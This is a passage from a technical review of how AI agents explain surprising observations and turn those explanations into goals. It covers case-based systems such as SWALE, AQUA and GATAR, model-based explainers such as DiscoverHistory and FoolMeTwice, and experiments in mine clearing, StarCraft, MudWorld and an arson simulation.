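A retrieved pattern seldom fits a new case without changes. Horses do not jog for recreation, so SWALE replaces jogging with racing and hypothesizes that the strain of a race overtaxed a heart defect. The pattern from the singer Janis Joplin, who took recreational drugs under the stress of stardom and died of an overdose, needs more changes. SWALE drops the stress and the recreation, keeps the overdose, and searches for another reason a racehorse might have drugs in its body. It finds in its stored knowledge that people sometimes give racehorses drugs to improve their performance, and hypothesizes an accidental overdose of those drugs.

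Finally, SWALE checks whether each candidate explains why the original expectation failed, is believable, and gives enough detail. To judge believability, it treats the candidate as another piece of news and looks for new discrepancies. For example, the hypothesis that Swale ate something poisonous in a restaurant fails because horses do not normally eat in restaurants and restaurant food is normally safe. When a candidate fails, the evaluator sends a description of the problem to the part of the program that makes changes, which uses it to choose a repair. Evaluation and repair alternate until a candidate passes or the program runs out of repairs or time.

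The heart defect and the overdose are both sensible guesses that people in racing could have made. But the true cause is unknown, so the example cannot show how often such guesses are right.

SWALE's first test shows that a purely causal account of a surprise can miss why the expectation was wrong. Schank and Leake imagine a diner who has a bad meal at a restaurant that a guide had recommended. An incompetent chef would explain the meal, while a guide that always praises its advertisers would explain the mistaken expectation. Only learning about the guide would help the diner choose better next time. DiscoverHistory explains both the event and the mistaken expectation with the same repair, because the agent had been wrong about the hidden pit that stopped the rover. But it cannot conclude that one of its rules or sources is unreliable.

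### Questions that wait for an answer

Ashwin Ram designed AQUA (Asking Questions and Understanding Answers) around what a reader does not yet know. In *AQUA*, Ram (1993) describes the program's memory as always having gaps, each of which raises a question that stays in memory until something answers it. AQUA read newspaper stories about terrorism. Its memory held about 700 concepts, including 10 specific explanation patterns and about 20 abstract ones, such as a person acting without knowing what the result would be.

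One of AQUA's stories comes from a 1985 newspaper report about a 16-year-old Lebanese boy whom Israeli troops captured shortly before he was due to carry out a suicide car bombing. AQUA checks whether the boy wanted the outcome of the bombing and finds a discrepancy, because his death would violate his goal of staying alive. The program then looks for patterns that match the type of discrepancy, the kind of event and any stereotype that fits the person. The obvious stereotype is the religious fanatic, who values the cause above his own life.

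AQUA turns each premise that the story has not yet confirmed into a question to verify, then suspends the explanation and reads on for the answers. It accepts the explanation and rejects its rivals if the answers confirm every premise, and it rejects the explanation if any answer is negative. In this story, the boy was not a fanatic. He spent his free time riding a motorcycle and playing pinball, and the group had blackmailed him by threatening his parents.

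AQUA's questions guide which observations it attends to and which it ignores. This would suit an agent with limited sensors, which could look for the fact that would decide between explanations instead of waiting to come across it. But AQUA's rule that confirming one explanation refutes the others assumes that each event has only one correct explanation. The boy might have been both under threat and unhappy, and each might have contributed.

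### Good for what?

Leake makes a similar point with the example of John, who breaks into a cash machine. The possible explanations are that John owed money to a loan shark, that he thought robbing a cash machine was more likely to succeed than robbing a bank, that he was standing in for Mark, who was ill, and that the bank had removed the security camera for repair. These could all be true together, but a childhood friend who wonders what drove John to crime needs to know about the debt, while a bank official who wonders how he got away with it needs to know about the camera. Leake concludes that the best explanation is the one that supplies the information the explainer was looking for, and that plausibility alone is not enough to identify it.

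ACCEPTER, a successor to SWALE, applies this idea to six tasks: resolving a discrepancy, predicting, preventing, repairing, assigning blame and assigning responsibility. Each task needs different information. To prevent an event, it is enough to know one necessary condition that somebody can change. To predict one, the explainer needs a cause that can be detected early enough to be useful, so "the company made strong profits" does not help an investor who learns of the profits when everyone else does. A car buyer may only need to know that a brand often breaks down, but a mechanic needs to know which part to replace.

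Leake himself wrote that almost all the literature on abduction took the opposite view and judged explanations by plausibility alone. There are good reasons for that. Whether a fishing boat laid a mine does not depend on what the agent wants to do about it, and an agent that counted usefulness as evidence would favor causes it could remove. An agent's goals also change, and an explanation fitted to an old goal may have to be worked out again, whereas DiscoverHistory's account of the past remains valid. A standard that ignores the agent's goals also lets researchers score an explanation against what really happened, as Molineaux and Aha did in the patrol experiment.

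Much of this disagreement depends on whether the candidate explanations exclude one another. John's debt and the missing camera can both be true, so choosing between them means choosing which truth to look for, and the explainer's purpose is a good guide to that. If a mine is in the wrong place either because a boat laid it or because the tide moved it, the agent's purpose gives no reason to believe one explanation over the other. Purpose can still affect how sure the agent should be before it acts. Leake mentions a doctor who wants a firm diagnosis before a risky operation, a case that defenders of the plausibility view also accept. He also says that a good explanation in a humorous context may be obviously false, but that exception does not apply to an agent choosing its next goal.

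The strongest reason for an agent to consider the purpose of an explanation is that doing so saves work. A stuck rover needs to know that there is a pit under it, but it doesn't have to explain how the pit formed.

### A mine where none should be

Michael Cox and Ram later developed AQUA into Meta-AQUA. In *Case-Based Explanations and Goal Specific Resource Estimations*, Gogineni, Kondrakunta and colleagues (2020) used Meta-AQUA as the explainer inside MIDCA, a general design for agents that perceive, plan, act and monitor their own reasoning, and called the combination GATAR. In simulation, GATAR directs an underwater vehicle that clears mines from two areas of a shipping lane. It treats a mine anywhere else as a discrepancy and consults patterns that domain experts have written for the system.

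| Stored explanation | What it can explain | Goals it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| A fishing vessel laid the mine | One mine in a clear area | Apprehend the vessel; clear the area; reroute the ships |
| The vehicle's sensor has failed | One mine in a clear area, or none where expected | Recalibrate or change the sensor; send another vehicle |
| The tide moved the mines | One or more mines in a clear area, or none where expected | Clear the area |
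| Earlier reconnaissance failed | Several mines in a clear area | Report the agent responsible; clear all such areas; reroute the ships |
| An enemy ship laid a circle of mines | Several mines in a clear area | Apprehend the ship; clear the area; reroute the ships |
| An aircraft laid a line of mines | Several mines in a clear area | Report the aircraft; clear the area; reroute the ships |
| The vehicle mistook a harmless object for a mine | One or more apparent mines | Recalibrate or change the sensor; send another vehicle |

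A single unexpected mine matches four of these patterns, and their goals have little in common. GATAR chooses between them with Bayes' rule, which revises the probability of a hypothesis X in the light of evidence e:

P(X | e) = P(e | X) · P(X) / P(e).

The experts supply the prior probabilities before the mission, and the agent selects the pattern with the highest probability given what it has observed. In a worked example, GATAR meets a mine on its way to the shipping lane. The fishing-vessel explanation has a probability of 0.5, sensor failure 0.14 and the tide 0.08, because only the first has any supporting evidence. GATAR therefore forms the goal of reporting a fishing vessel and expects no more mines in that area. When it finds another, it drops that goal and switches to the aircraft explanation, which leads it to expect a straight line of mines.

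In 2019 the researchers tested this method of selection against an agent that retrieved the same patterns but chose among them at random. Both agents could draw on ten patterns. Nine ships, in three groups of three, tried to cross the lane, and the score was the number that arrived without hitting a mine. The first group set off after a delay, which the researchers varied in 15-second steps, and the other two followed 15 and 30 seconds behind it. Each agent made five runs at each delay.

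In one arrangement, an aircraft had laid all the mines in lines. GATAR saved more ships than the random agent at every delay above 0.25 minutes. It saved all nine at 1.25 minutes, while the random agent did not save all nine even at 2.5 minutes.

In the other arrangement, an enemy ship had laid the mines between the two areas, so GATAR's experience with earlier lines of mines was misleading. It began by searching along a line, found that the mines did not lie on one, and changed to a more thorough search. It again saved all nine ships at a delay of 1.25 minutes, but it outperformed the random agent only at delays above 0.75 minutes. At the shortest delay, it lost every ship, while the random agent occasionally saved one. If the wrong explanation slowed GATAR, one would expect it to need a longer delay than in the previous arrangement to outperform the random agent.

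Random choice is a weak baseline. The researchers did not test an agent that always chose the pattern with the highest prior probability, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the evidence from that of the experts' estimates. It also used only two arrangements of mines, so it shows little about what happens when those estimates are poor.

The 2020 experiment kept the same explanation method but varied how the agent chose goals. Over ten scenarios with randomly placed mines, GATAR picked the highest-priority goal that it had the resources to achieve. One comparison agent picked among its goals at random, and another ignored unexpected mines. When the ships left at the same time as the vehicle, about 17 per cent got through with every agent. With longer delays, GATAR did best. The random agent sometimes chased the enemy while mines remained in the lane, and it did worse with a delay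 of 200 seconds than with one of 150. A correct explanation can therefore still suggest a goal that the agent should not pursue first.

### Rules in place of cases

The StarCraft agent EISBot uses an even simpler method, with hand-written rules that map discrepancies directly to explanations. StarCraft is a strategy game in which players see only part of the map and must infer their opponents' plans. In *Applying Goal-Driven Autonomy to StarCraft*, Weber, Mateas and Jhala (2010) gave the agent five kinds of discrepancy and seven possible explanations. For example, a lurker egg hatches into a unit that can hide itself, so when EISBot sees one, it infers that the opponent is building cloaked units and forms the goal of building units that can detect them.

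EISBot won 73 per cent of 300 games against the game's built-in opponent. Against people on a competitive server, it won 37 of 100 games and outranked 48 per cent of players. Weber and colleagues did not test it without its explanations, so these results measure the whole agent. A rule of this kind takes almost no time to apply, which matters in a real-time game, but it always gives the same explanation for the same sign and cannot adapt it.

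### Event models and stored cases compared

An event model has to give the preconditions and effects of everything that can happen, and DiscoverHistory reasons as if that list were complete. A case library is not assumed to be complete, and Leake argues that past cases can even capture factors that nobody has written down. If a car breaks down with the same symptoms as a similar car did before, the old explanation may well hold again, even if the reason is a feature of the engine that the program has no information about. However, a case library takes work to build, whereas a planning agent already has its event model. Somebody has to collect the cases, index them and write the strategies for adapting them. SWALE also needed a fact about racehorses, unrelated to Janis Joplin, to propose the drug overdose.

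Ram uses cases partly for efficiency, since retrieving one large structure should take less work than building it from many small rules. He states this as an assumption, and Leake's comparison with rule-based methods includes no timings either. DiscoverHistory kept up with events in the patrol experiment, so building an explanation from scratch is not always slow. The speed of a case-based explainer depends on its index. Schank and Leake concede that people often fail to recall relevant analogies, and a larger library does not help a program that fails in the same way. Adaptation can also go on indefinitely. The SWALE Project's *Creativity by Case-Based Reasoning (CBR)* lists when to stop as one of the team's unanswered questions about deliberately using patterns that do not fit.

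The two families also handle new situations differently. DiscoverHistory can combine known events that have never been seen together, so it can explain a surprise caused by a gust of wind, a pit and a faulty compass, though the search takes longer. GATAR adopts one pattern at a time, so it would need a pattern for that combination. However, SWALE can adapt an explanation from a runner to a horse, while DiscoverHistory can apply an event only where its model already allows it.

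A case-based explainer tends to be misled by resemblance, as when AQUA applies its religious-fanatic explanation to a bomber who fits the stereotype. Its checks are also local. ACCEPTER compares an explanation's assumptions and links with standard patterns but does not work out how conflicts might interact, so it may accept an explanation that contradicts something it learned earlier. DiscoverHistory would reject that explanation because it checks the whole history. SWALE also stores each explanation it accepts for reuse, including those for Swale's death, whose true cause is unknown, so a mistaken guess can become the starting point for a later explanation.

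DiscoverHistory typically errs by producing a history that is consistent but unlikely. Leake objects to ranking explanations by the number of assumptions they need, because two commonplace assumptions may be more probable than one strange one. A search that stops at the fewest repairs never reaches the explanation with two commonplace assumptions. GATAR's probabilities could rank the two explanations correctly if the experts' figures were right and someone had stored both explanations.

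## When no known event fits the observations

DiscoverHistory and GATAR both choose among causes that somebody described in advance. When the true cause is not one of them, DiscoverHistory's search may find nothing. A failed search is evidence that the model lacks an event, because if the model were complete, the true history would be among those the algorithm can build. The 2012 agent didn't use this evidence and simply started a new history. Molineaux and Aha's 2014 agent, FoolMeTwice, extends ARTUE to use it. When FoolMeTwice cannot explain a discrepancy, it infers a description of the missing event and uses that description in later plans and explanations.

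### A wrong assumption or a wrong model

Most discrepancies don't show that a model is wrong. A rover that assumed firm ground and got stuck in a pit had a good model and a bad assumption. Molineaux and Aha had defined the difference a year earlier, in a paper for the workshop volume *Goal Reasoning*, edited by Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila (2013). Let β be the agent's model, O its observations and X its expectations. A discrepancy contradicts the agent's expectations if

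X ∪ O ∪ β ⊨ ⊥,

where ⊥ stands for a contradiction. The expectations depend on what the agent has assumed about facts it cannot observe. Let Θ contain everything it could assume, and let X(θ) be the expectations it would have had under a particular set of assumptions θ. The discrepancy contradicts the model itself if

X(θ) ∪ O ∪ β ⊨ ⊥ for every θ ⊆ Θ.

Molineaux and Aha take their example from *The Princess Bride*, a novel whose hero, Westley, crosses a swamp where flames shoot out of the ground. If Westley knows about fire spouts but assumes there is none behind the next tree, a burst of flame there contradicts his expectations. He can remove the contradiction by supposing that there was a spout after all. If he has no model of fire spouts, this doesn't help, because nothing he knows connects a spout with a flame.

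Checking the definition directly would mean trying every set of assumptions, which is impractical even on a small map, so FoolMeTwice relies on DiscoverHistory's search instead. If the search finds a plausible history, at least one set of assumptions fits the observations and the model is not contradicted. If it finds none, the agent concludes that the model is wrong, although the search may only have reached its limit.

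### Dating an event nobody saw

The agent still has to work out when the unknown event happened. In a partially observable world, the event may have changed only a hidden fact, which later triggered a known event.

Suppose a rover collects water in a flask. Its model includes a leak event, in which a full, cracked flask empties and wets the ground. The rover can observe whether the flask is full and whether the ground is wet, but it cannot observe cracks. Its model doesn't include jolts cracking the flask. The rover fills the flask, sees that it stays full, pours the water into a tank, drives over some rocks and fills the flask again. This time it finds the flask empty and the ground wet.

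A leak would account for both observations, but it requires a crack. The agent cannot suppose the crack was there from the start, because the flask would then have leaked the first time. No event in the model produces cracks, so the search fails. The event missing from the model happened on the rocks, some time before the discrepancy. An agent that looked only at the moment of the discrepancy would blame the act of filling the flask.

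### Placeholders and their price

FoolMeTwice uses a version of DiscoverHistory that can also handle an inconsistency by adding what Molineaux and Aha call a patch. For an inconsistency (p, o, o′), the algorithm inserts a placeholder event between o and o′ whose only precondition is that p is false and whose only effect is to make p true. Because it changes no other fact, a patch does not create further inconsistencies. It marks a point where something unknown must have made p true, and the algorithm still counts the patched history as inconsistent.

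Patches could cover up any discrepancy, so each one carries a high penalty of 10. Abandoning an event that the agent learned earlier carries a penalty of 5, and every other repair carries a penalty of 1. The agent adopts the history with the lowest total penalty, the "minimally inconsistent explanation", and treats its patches as traces of unknown events.

In the flask example, adding the leak costs 1 and patching in the crack costs 10, for a total of 11. Patching the two observations separately, as if one unknown event had emptied the flask and another had wet the ground, costs 20, so the agent chooses the crack. It can also narrow down when the crack appeared, since a crack that appeared before the rover had emptied the flask would have caused a leak then.

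The crack has the lower cost only because the leak explains two observations. If the rover could not see the ground, patching the empty flask directly would cost 10, while the crack would cost 11. The rover would then conclude that something unknown had emptied the flask just after it was filled, and go on to learn about the wrong event.

With the limit of 50 repairs, the worst case is about 10¹⁵ histories if each step has two possible repairs, and 10⁵⁰ if it has ten. The actual searches ended far sooner. Those of the 2013 version, which had a limit of 20 repairs, took less than a minute each.

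### Learning what triggers the event

To find out what triggers an unknown event, FoolMeTwice uses FOIL-PS, an adaptation of the rule-learning program FOIL. Molineaux and Aha illustrate it with the swamp's quicksand. When Westley's companion, Buttercup, suddenly starts to sink, the agent patches its history. It then reconstructs every state between the two conflicting occurrences and puts these states in a "bag", since any of them might have triggered the event. All the states outside such bags serve as counterexamples. FOIL-PS builds up a condition one fact at a time, looking for one that holds in at least one state from each bag and in none of the counterexamples. If no single condition covers all the bags, it adds others. In this case, the condition might be that Buttercup is not yet sinking and is at a sandy location. The agent turns this into a new event whose effect is that Buttercup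 sinks. The location is a variable, so the event applies to any sandy place, but the effect names Buttercup, so the agent could not use the event to predict that Westley would sink.

A learned event is a guess, and the agent reconsiders it after each scenario. If Buttercup sinks again and the new event does not cover the case, the agent deletes everything it has learned about the causes of sinking and relearns them from the larger set of examples. If she stands on sand and does not sink, the event's prediction was wrong, and the search can abandon the event at a cost of 5. This is less than the cost of a patch, so the agent does not invent a second unknown event to cancel the first. It is also more than the cost of an ordinary repair, which keeps the agent from abandoning learned events too readily.

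FOIL-PS learns only conditions made up of facts that are true or false, so it could not learn that a flask cracks above a certain temperature, or that a leak gets worse with pressure.

### Two worlds with one event missing

Molineaux and Aha tested FoolMeTwice in two simulated domains, each with one event that the agent's model lacked and that depended on a hidden fact.

| | Satellites | MudWorld |
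|---|---|---|
| Task | Three satellites with 12 instruments take five images | A robot crosses a six-by-six grid, at least four steps from start to destination |
| Missing event | Photographing an object that is too bright breaks the lens | Entering mud halves the robot's speed until it leaves |
| Hidden fact | Which objects are too bright | Which squares are muddy (each has a 40 per cent chance) |
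| Available clue | Lens flare during calibration | A signal on entering a square next to mud |
| Cost of ignorance | 10 units of time to repair a lens, against 1 to turn a satellite | Twice as long on each muddy square |

They generated 50 training and 25 test scenarios for each domain and repeated the experiment ten times, with five new training scenarios each time. They measured how long the agent took to achieve its goals in the test scenarios, and compared FoolMeTwice with a version that had the complete model from the start and one that kept the incomplete model and learned nothing.

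After one training scenario, FoolMeTwice's plans took significantly less time than those it made with its initial model (p < .05). Within five scenarios, it had gained more than 90 per cent "with respect to the optimal performance", which presumably means it had closed over nine-tenths of the gap between the other two versions. In the 2013 experiment, which used only MudWorld, it matched the version with the complete model after two scenarios. The task was easier in that experiment because the robot could see the mud itself from a neighbouring square.

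Learning did not always save computing time. In Satellites, the agent's running time rose at first because some of its early event models were slow to compute with.

These are clear results for small problems. Each domain had one missing event, the event was deterministic, and a clue to the hidden fact was available in advance. With several missing events, their effects could overlap in the same bags, and FOIL-PS would have more trouble separating them. Molineaux and Aha did not compare FoolMeTwice with other learning programs, and they acknowledge that programs that learn the conditional effects of an agent's own actions might do well on these tasks. For example, a robot could learn that moving is slow on muddy ground without modeling exogenous events. The test also measured the cost of plans rather than the accuracy of the learned events, since several models can make the same predictions.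 An inaccurate model would therefore score well if its plans avoided the mud.

### Explaining the evidence away

FoolMeTwice learns only when it fails to explain something, so it can't learn when the rest of its model is flexible enough to account for the evidence in some other way. A model counts as contradicted only if there is a contradiction under *every* set of assumptions. Each further assumption that a designer permits gives the agent another possible way to explain the evidence, so it can only make model errors harder to detect.

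Suppose the designer of MudWorld had included headwinds, a hidden feature of some squares that, like mud, halves the robot's speed. When mud slows the robot, DiscoverHistory can add a headwind event and assume that the square was windy all along, at a cost of 2. The search succeeds, so the agent doesn't look for a missing event. Its explanation is useful for a while, because the robot will avoid that square if it comes back. But the agent never connects the delay with the signal that warns of mud, so on every new map it is delayed again and explains the delay the same way.

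The ranking makes this more likely, because nine ordinary repairs still rank ahead of one patch. Molineaux and Aha defend the ranking on the ground that a known event is more plausible than an unknown one, if each is considered independently. That is reasonable for one delay but much less so for the tenth in a row. The agent, however, adds up the repairs in each history without checking whether it keeps assuming the same unlikely event. An agent that knew how often headwinds normally occur could notice that it was inferring them on two squares out of five, and treat that as a discrepancy too.

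The 2015 version of DiscoverHistory is more prone to this problem because it can assume that other agents acted unseen, and such actions need no cause. A robot whose model lacks rockfalls might find a path blocked and conclude that a soldier had put something across it. Restricting the robot's assumptions would help it discover rockfalls but would also prevent it from recognising when a soldier really did block the path.

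Molineaux and Aha recognise that an incorrect explanation can hide an unknown event, and that the agent can also invent an event because its search ran out of time or depth. The agent can abandon an invented event when predictions based on it fail. If it explains away a real event, its history of events remains consistent, so it has no reason to look again. The experiments do not show how often either error occurs. The number of failed explanations tended to fall as FoolMeTwice learned, but it would also fall if the agent were getting better at explaining things away. The shorter completion times are better evidence that the agent was learning something true about the mud and the bright objects.

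### Repairing a model after the world changes

FoolMeTwice learns after a scenario is over, so it does not help the agent during its first encounter with an unknown event. Bobrow, Brinn and colleagues address that first encounter in another paper in the volume edited by Aha and colleagues, using a simulated car that has never driven on ice. When the car begins a turn on an icy patch, it stops responding to the wheel as predicted. A driver that only corrects its course turns the wheel further and crashes into a building. Their agent suspends its route, adopts the goal of regaining control, steers in the direction the car is sliding and brakes. It misses the turning but stops safely and plans a new route. It then looks for what was different when it lost control, identifies the ice, and drives round the next patch. The agent could identify the ice because it was visible when the car slid. It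 does not reconstruct a history, so it could not find a cause that lay several steps back, like the jolt that cracked the flask.

A model that was correct when it was designed can also become wrong because the world changes. Klenk, Piotrowski and colleagues, in *Model-Based Novelty Adaptation for Open-World AI*, point out that chess players can take up bughouse, a variant with different rules, whereas programs that play a game better than any human can struggle after a minor change to it. Klenk had earlier worked on DiscoverHistory, and the group also included de Kleer, who designed the assumption-based truth maintenance system. Their work led to HYDRA, which Stern, Piotrowski and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Model-Based Adaptation to Novelty in Open-World AI*. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open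 Worlds*, describe its job as detecting that the environment has changed from its original setup, working out how, and adapting the agent's models to match.

HYDRA's models are written in PDDL+, the language designers use to describe worlds for DHAgent, but HYDRA searches through possible changes to the model, whereas DiscoverHistory searches through possible histories. If a thrown ball keeps landing short, for example, a repair might raise the model's value for gravity. HYDRA's test domains include balancing a pole on a moving cart, launching birds at targets in a video game and a task in Minecraft. These involve continuous quantities, which FoolMeTwice's learning cannot handle. *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, 2023) reports that the approach deals with "a class of novelties" very quickly and in a way that people can interpret.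 The limit to one class matters because the search can find only the kinds of model change it was designed to make.

A gust of wind can also make a ball land short. An agent that always repairs its model could change a correct rule because of one gust, while an agent that always revises its history could assume a new gust for every throw. An agent needs repeated throws to tell a gust from stronger gravity, because stronger gravity affects every throw in the same way. It therefore has a reason to compare explanations across episodes, which DiscoverHistory does not do when it explains a discrepancy.

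Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Coltrane*, want an agent to recognise a change immediately and characterise it from the few observations available. They concentrate on changes that affect whether the agent can accomplish its task, so a harmless change need not start a search. *Learning to Bridge the Gap* (2024) instead combines planning with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions work, so that it can recover when a plan fails. The method needs no description of the missing event, which helps when nobody could have written one. Molineaux and Aha prefer event models because an agent can keep using them when its goals change, whereas behaviour learned for one reward may need substantial relearning.

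Language-model agents have begun to infer hidden rules as well. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work in business software, where changing one record can silently change another. After a task, the system proposes a rule that might explain an unexpected result and tests it in a fresh copy of the software. In 64 such checks with four language models, it accepted 50 rules as proposed and eight after revision, and left six unresolved. In one case it guessed that an item's cost rises automatically above a threshold of 10,000 dollars, but trials below the threshold proved this wrong. Of the 54 facts the system stored, 49 fully matched the software's actual rules and five had incomplete conditions. With one of the models, storing rules without testing them left task completion at 80 per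 cent but reduced the share of runs that obeyed company policy from 95 to 85 per cent. This is weak evidence for testing, since the difference is only two tasks out of 20. The setting also made the problem easier, because the system could inspect the software's underlying records while it was learning and could test rules in a fresh copy of its environment, whereas a Mars rover has no such copy to test in.

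## How a wrong explanation leads to a wrong goal

An agent that has explained a discrepancy, whether by a known event or a newly learned one, still has to decide what to do. In the volume edited by Aha and colleagues, Michael Cox says the agent should infer the cause of the discrepancy and adopt the goal of removing that cause.

His simplest example is a mother whose normally calm baby starts crying in public. She knows that babies cry when they are hungry or need changing. She checks the nappy, finds it clean and concludes that the baby is hungry. Her explanation is the rule hungry(baby) → cry(baby), her goal is to make its condition false, ¬hungry(baby), and her plan is to get a bottle and feed the baby. If she had blamed the nappy without checking, she would have changed a clean nappy while the baby went on crying, because the procedure derives a goal from the explanation without testing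 whether the explanation is correct.

Explanations often contain several causes, and the agent must then choose which one to remove. Cox imagines a freight company whose planes are standing at an airport with nobody unloading them, because the workers are on strike over what they think are bad conditions and low pay. The management could raise pay, improve conditions, persuade the workers that conditions are fine, or bring in replacements. Cox doesn't want the agent to choose by comparing the costs of the resulting plans, because it would then have to plan before it had a goal. He suggests that it ask why the workers chose not to unload the planes when they used to do so for the same pay. Since the pay hasn't changed, this points to the conditions. The agent should then ask whether the conditions have changed or only the workers' opinion of them.

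The sharper question helps only if its premise is true. If prices have risen, the same pay buys less than before, and the management may repair the canteen while the strike continues. The management's explanation would be correct, but it would have removed the wrong cause.

### Goals triggered by beliefs

In the framework ARTUE follows, the agent forms a goal from the current state, the discrepancy and the explanation. ARTUE did this with explicit rules, which Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011) call principles in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*. Experts write the principles, and each one describes a situation, the goal it calls for and how important that goal is. At the time, ARTUE generated its explanations with an assumption-based truth maintenance system of the kind de Kleer designed.

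A principle can therefore respond to an inferred fact as well as an observed one. Suppose one principle calls for clearing any mines near a shipping route. A ship founders, and the agent infers that it struck a mine. No sensor has detected a mine, but the agent now believes there is one, so the principle applies. An agent that responded only to what it could see would be of little use against mines and submarines. But a mistaken belief triggers the same goal, and the goal's importance depends on how dangerous a mine would be, regardless of how likely it is that one is there.

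Powell and colleagues also built T-ARTUE, a version that learns from an expert which goal to choose. It stores each situation as a case containing the state, the discrepancy, the explanation and the expert's goal. A situation contains 40 to 70 statements, and observed and inferred statements all start with a weight of 1. In a new situation, T-ARTUE scores each case by its weighted share of matching statements, adjusted for the importance of the goal, and adopts the goal of the highest-scoring case.

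With experience, T-ARTUE shifts the weight towards the statements that matter, typically between one and five. This improves its choices but makes it more sensitive to a false belief about one of those statements. One error changes the match by 2 per cent when 50 statements have equal weight, but by a third when three statements share all the weight equally.

T-ARTUE can also choose the wrong goal when its explanation is right. In one of Powell and colleagues' examples, it sends a ship to shelter partly because of a helicopter's position, which has nothing to do with the storm. In another, it resumes a cargo delivery after a storm even though a nearby ship has asked for help.

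### Burning blocks

Paisner, Cox and colleagues (2014), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Cognitive Systems*, tested how explanation affects goals in a simulated building site. The agent, an early version of MIDCA, stacks rectangular blocks and adds a triangular roof to make a tower that represents a house. At each step, a hidden arsonist has a 0.4 probability of setting a block on fire. MIDCA sees every fire but never the arsonist.

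Heat, fuel and oxygen explain how a block burns, and removing the oxygen puts the fire out. Paisner and colleagues want the agent to ask why the fire started. If the fire was an accident caused by poor safety, putting it out deals with the immediate problem. If an arsonist lit it, he will light others, so the agent should catch him.

MIDCA's explainer, built on Meta-AQUA, has a stored pattern for arson in which a criminal lights an object with an ignition device and the heat makes the object burn. The system works back to the deepest cause, the lighting of the object, which it could prevent by removing either the person or the device. It chooses the person and forms the goal of apprehending the arsonist.

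Paisner and colleagues compared three agents over 1,000 steps. An agent scored a point for each block that was not burning when its tower was completed, and completing a tower automatically put out all fires.

| Agent | Response to fires | Towers completed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed list of building goals | None | Most | About 238 |
| Chooses goals by rules learned from examples | Puts them out | Fewer | 367 |
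| Uses the learned rules and the arson explanation | Catches the arsonist | Nearly as many as the first agent | 584 |

The first agent's score follows from the statement that 367 was 54.2 per cent better. Paisner and colleagues also describe 584 as 245.4 per cent better than the first agent's score, but this appears to be a slip, since 584 is about 245 per cent *of* that score, or 145 per cent better. Catching the arsonist took some time, but no fires started afterwards, so the agent could spend the rest of the run building.

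The second agent did not explain the fires, but it acted as if it had mistaken every one for an accident. The difference between 367 and 584, a little over a third of the higher score, is therefore a rough measure of how much that mistake lowers the score in this world.

The experiment could not measure the opposite mistake, blaming the arsonist for a fire he did not start, because he started every fire. The agent blamed him after a single fire, although Paisner and colleagues suggest in the same paper that a second fire in quick succession might be needed to justify an investigation.

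The high rate of fires also made it reasonable to look for an arsonist. At 0.4 fires per step, an arsonist who stays free could light about 400 in 1,000 steps. If putting out each fire takes one action, a search that takes 20 actions is worthwhile on average if the probability of arson is above 5 per cent. Where fires are rare, the same search could take more actions than it saves, but a rule that turns a cause directly into a goal does not take the fire rate into account. Paisner and colleagues acknowledge that the example is too simple to generalise from easily.

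### A robot that follows its squad

To explain other people's actions, the agent also has to work out what they are trying to do. *Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues, 2015) presents a design for this step in the robot that accompanies an army patrol. Soldiers under fire are unlikely to stop and brief the robot, so it has to use what it sees and overhears.

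If a soldier shouts "Enemy sniper", the robot's language component turns this into statements that somebody exists, is holding a sniper rifle, and is not on the robot's team. The statements don't identify the person. If the robot already knows of a nearby sniper, labelled person1, DiscoverHistory identifies the person as person1, and the robot learns that person1 is not on its team.

DiscoverHistory also infers what the soldiers have just done. The robot passes these actions to a plan recogniser, which compares them with a library of known plans, each stored with its goal, and returns the closest match. For example, dropping behind a wall may match a plan for taking cover. The robot then selects a goal that fits with the team's, and its planner works out how to achieve it.

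The robot's goal thus depends on a chain of inferences about what the words meant, what happened, what the soldiers intend and how best to help. Gillespie and colleagues chose a recogniser that tolerates missing, mislabelled and superfluous actions, so a small mistake in the explanation need not change the goal. But the recogniser returns the best match from its library, so if the soldiers are doing something that the library doesn't include, the robot may help with a plan that nobody is carrying out.

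The recogniser's prediction also goes back to DiscoverHistory, which uses it to infer further actions. This saves search steps only if the predictions are correct, as Gillespie and colleagues state. If the squad is circling round to attack and the robot takes this for a retreat, DiscoverHistory may fill the gaps in the robot's observations with the steps of a retreat, making the recogniser's mistake look better supported. Gillespie and colleagues illustrate the system with a case study, which they call an initial proof of concept.

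### Surprises that need no response

An agent can also go wrong by forming a goal when it needs none. Kondrakunta and colleagues give the example of someone whose neighbours unexpectedly play loud music. The music is a problem if she is studying for an exam but not if she is doing her laundry, although the surprise and its cause are the same in both cases.

They call a discrepancy a problem when four conditions hold:

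- The agent observes something that it did not expect.
- The discrepancy restricts one of the agent's existing goals, which means that no plan can achieve the goal without removing the discrepancy.
- An explanation traces the discrepancy to a root cause.
- The agent did not intend that root cause.

The second condition is strict. If the student could take her books to a library, however far away, the music would not count as a problem, because a plan would exist that leaves it playing. A more practical definition would have to take into account how much harder the discrepancy makes the goal to achieve.

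One application of the idea is the underwater vehicle that clears mines. Its initial goals are to clear one area, clear another and return home. On the way to the first area, it meets a mine outside the shipping lane. The only relevant explanation pattern requires the mine to be inside the lane, so the agent finds no explanation, forms no new goal and carries on. Between the two areas, it meets a mine inside the lane. The pattern now applies, so the agent adopts the goal of removing the mine.

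This behaviour is sensible, but it seems to come more from the pattern than from the formal definition of a problem. None of the vehicle's three goals requires the stretch of lane between the areas to be clear, so by that definition the second mine may not be a problem either. The expert who wrote the pattern knew that the ships need the lane.

The method has two weaknesses that could make an agent miss a real problem. It treats a discrepancy as harmless if no pattern explains it, whereas FoolMeTwice treats a failed explanation as a sign that its model lacks an event. The method can also dismiss a harmless discrepancy that has a harmful cause. A mine outside the lane doesn't endanger ships that stay inside it, but if an enemy submarine laid the mine, there may soon be mines in the lane as well. To anticipate this, the agent would have to explain the mine before deciding whether to ignore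 it.

Explaining every event would take too long, so agents need a way to choose which ones to explain. MIDCA's explainer looks for causes only when an event is anomalous or interesting. Picking up a block is routine, but a burning block counts as interesting because it is violent. This filter would catch fires but might miss a slow problem, such as a dwindling supply of blocks.

### An explanation can fail in its details

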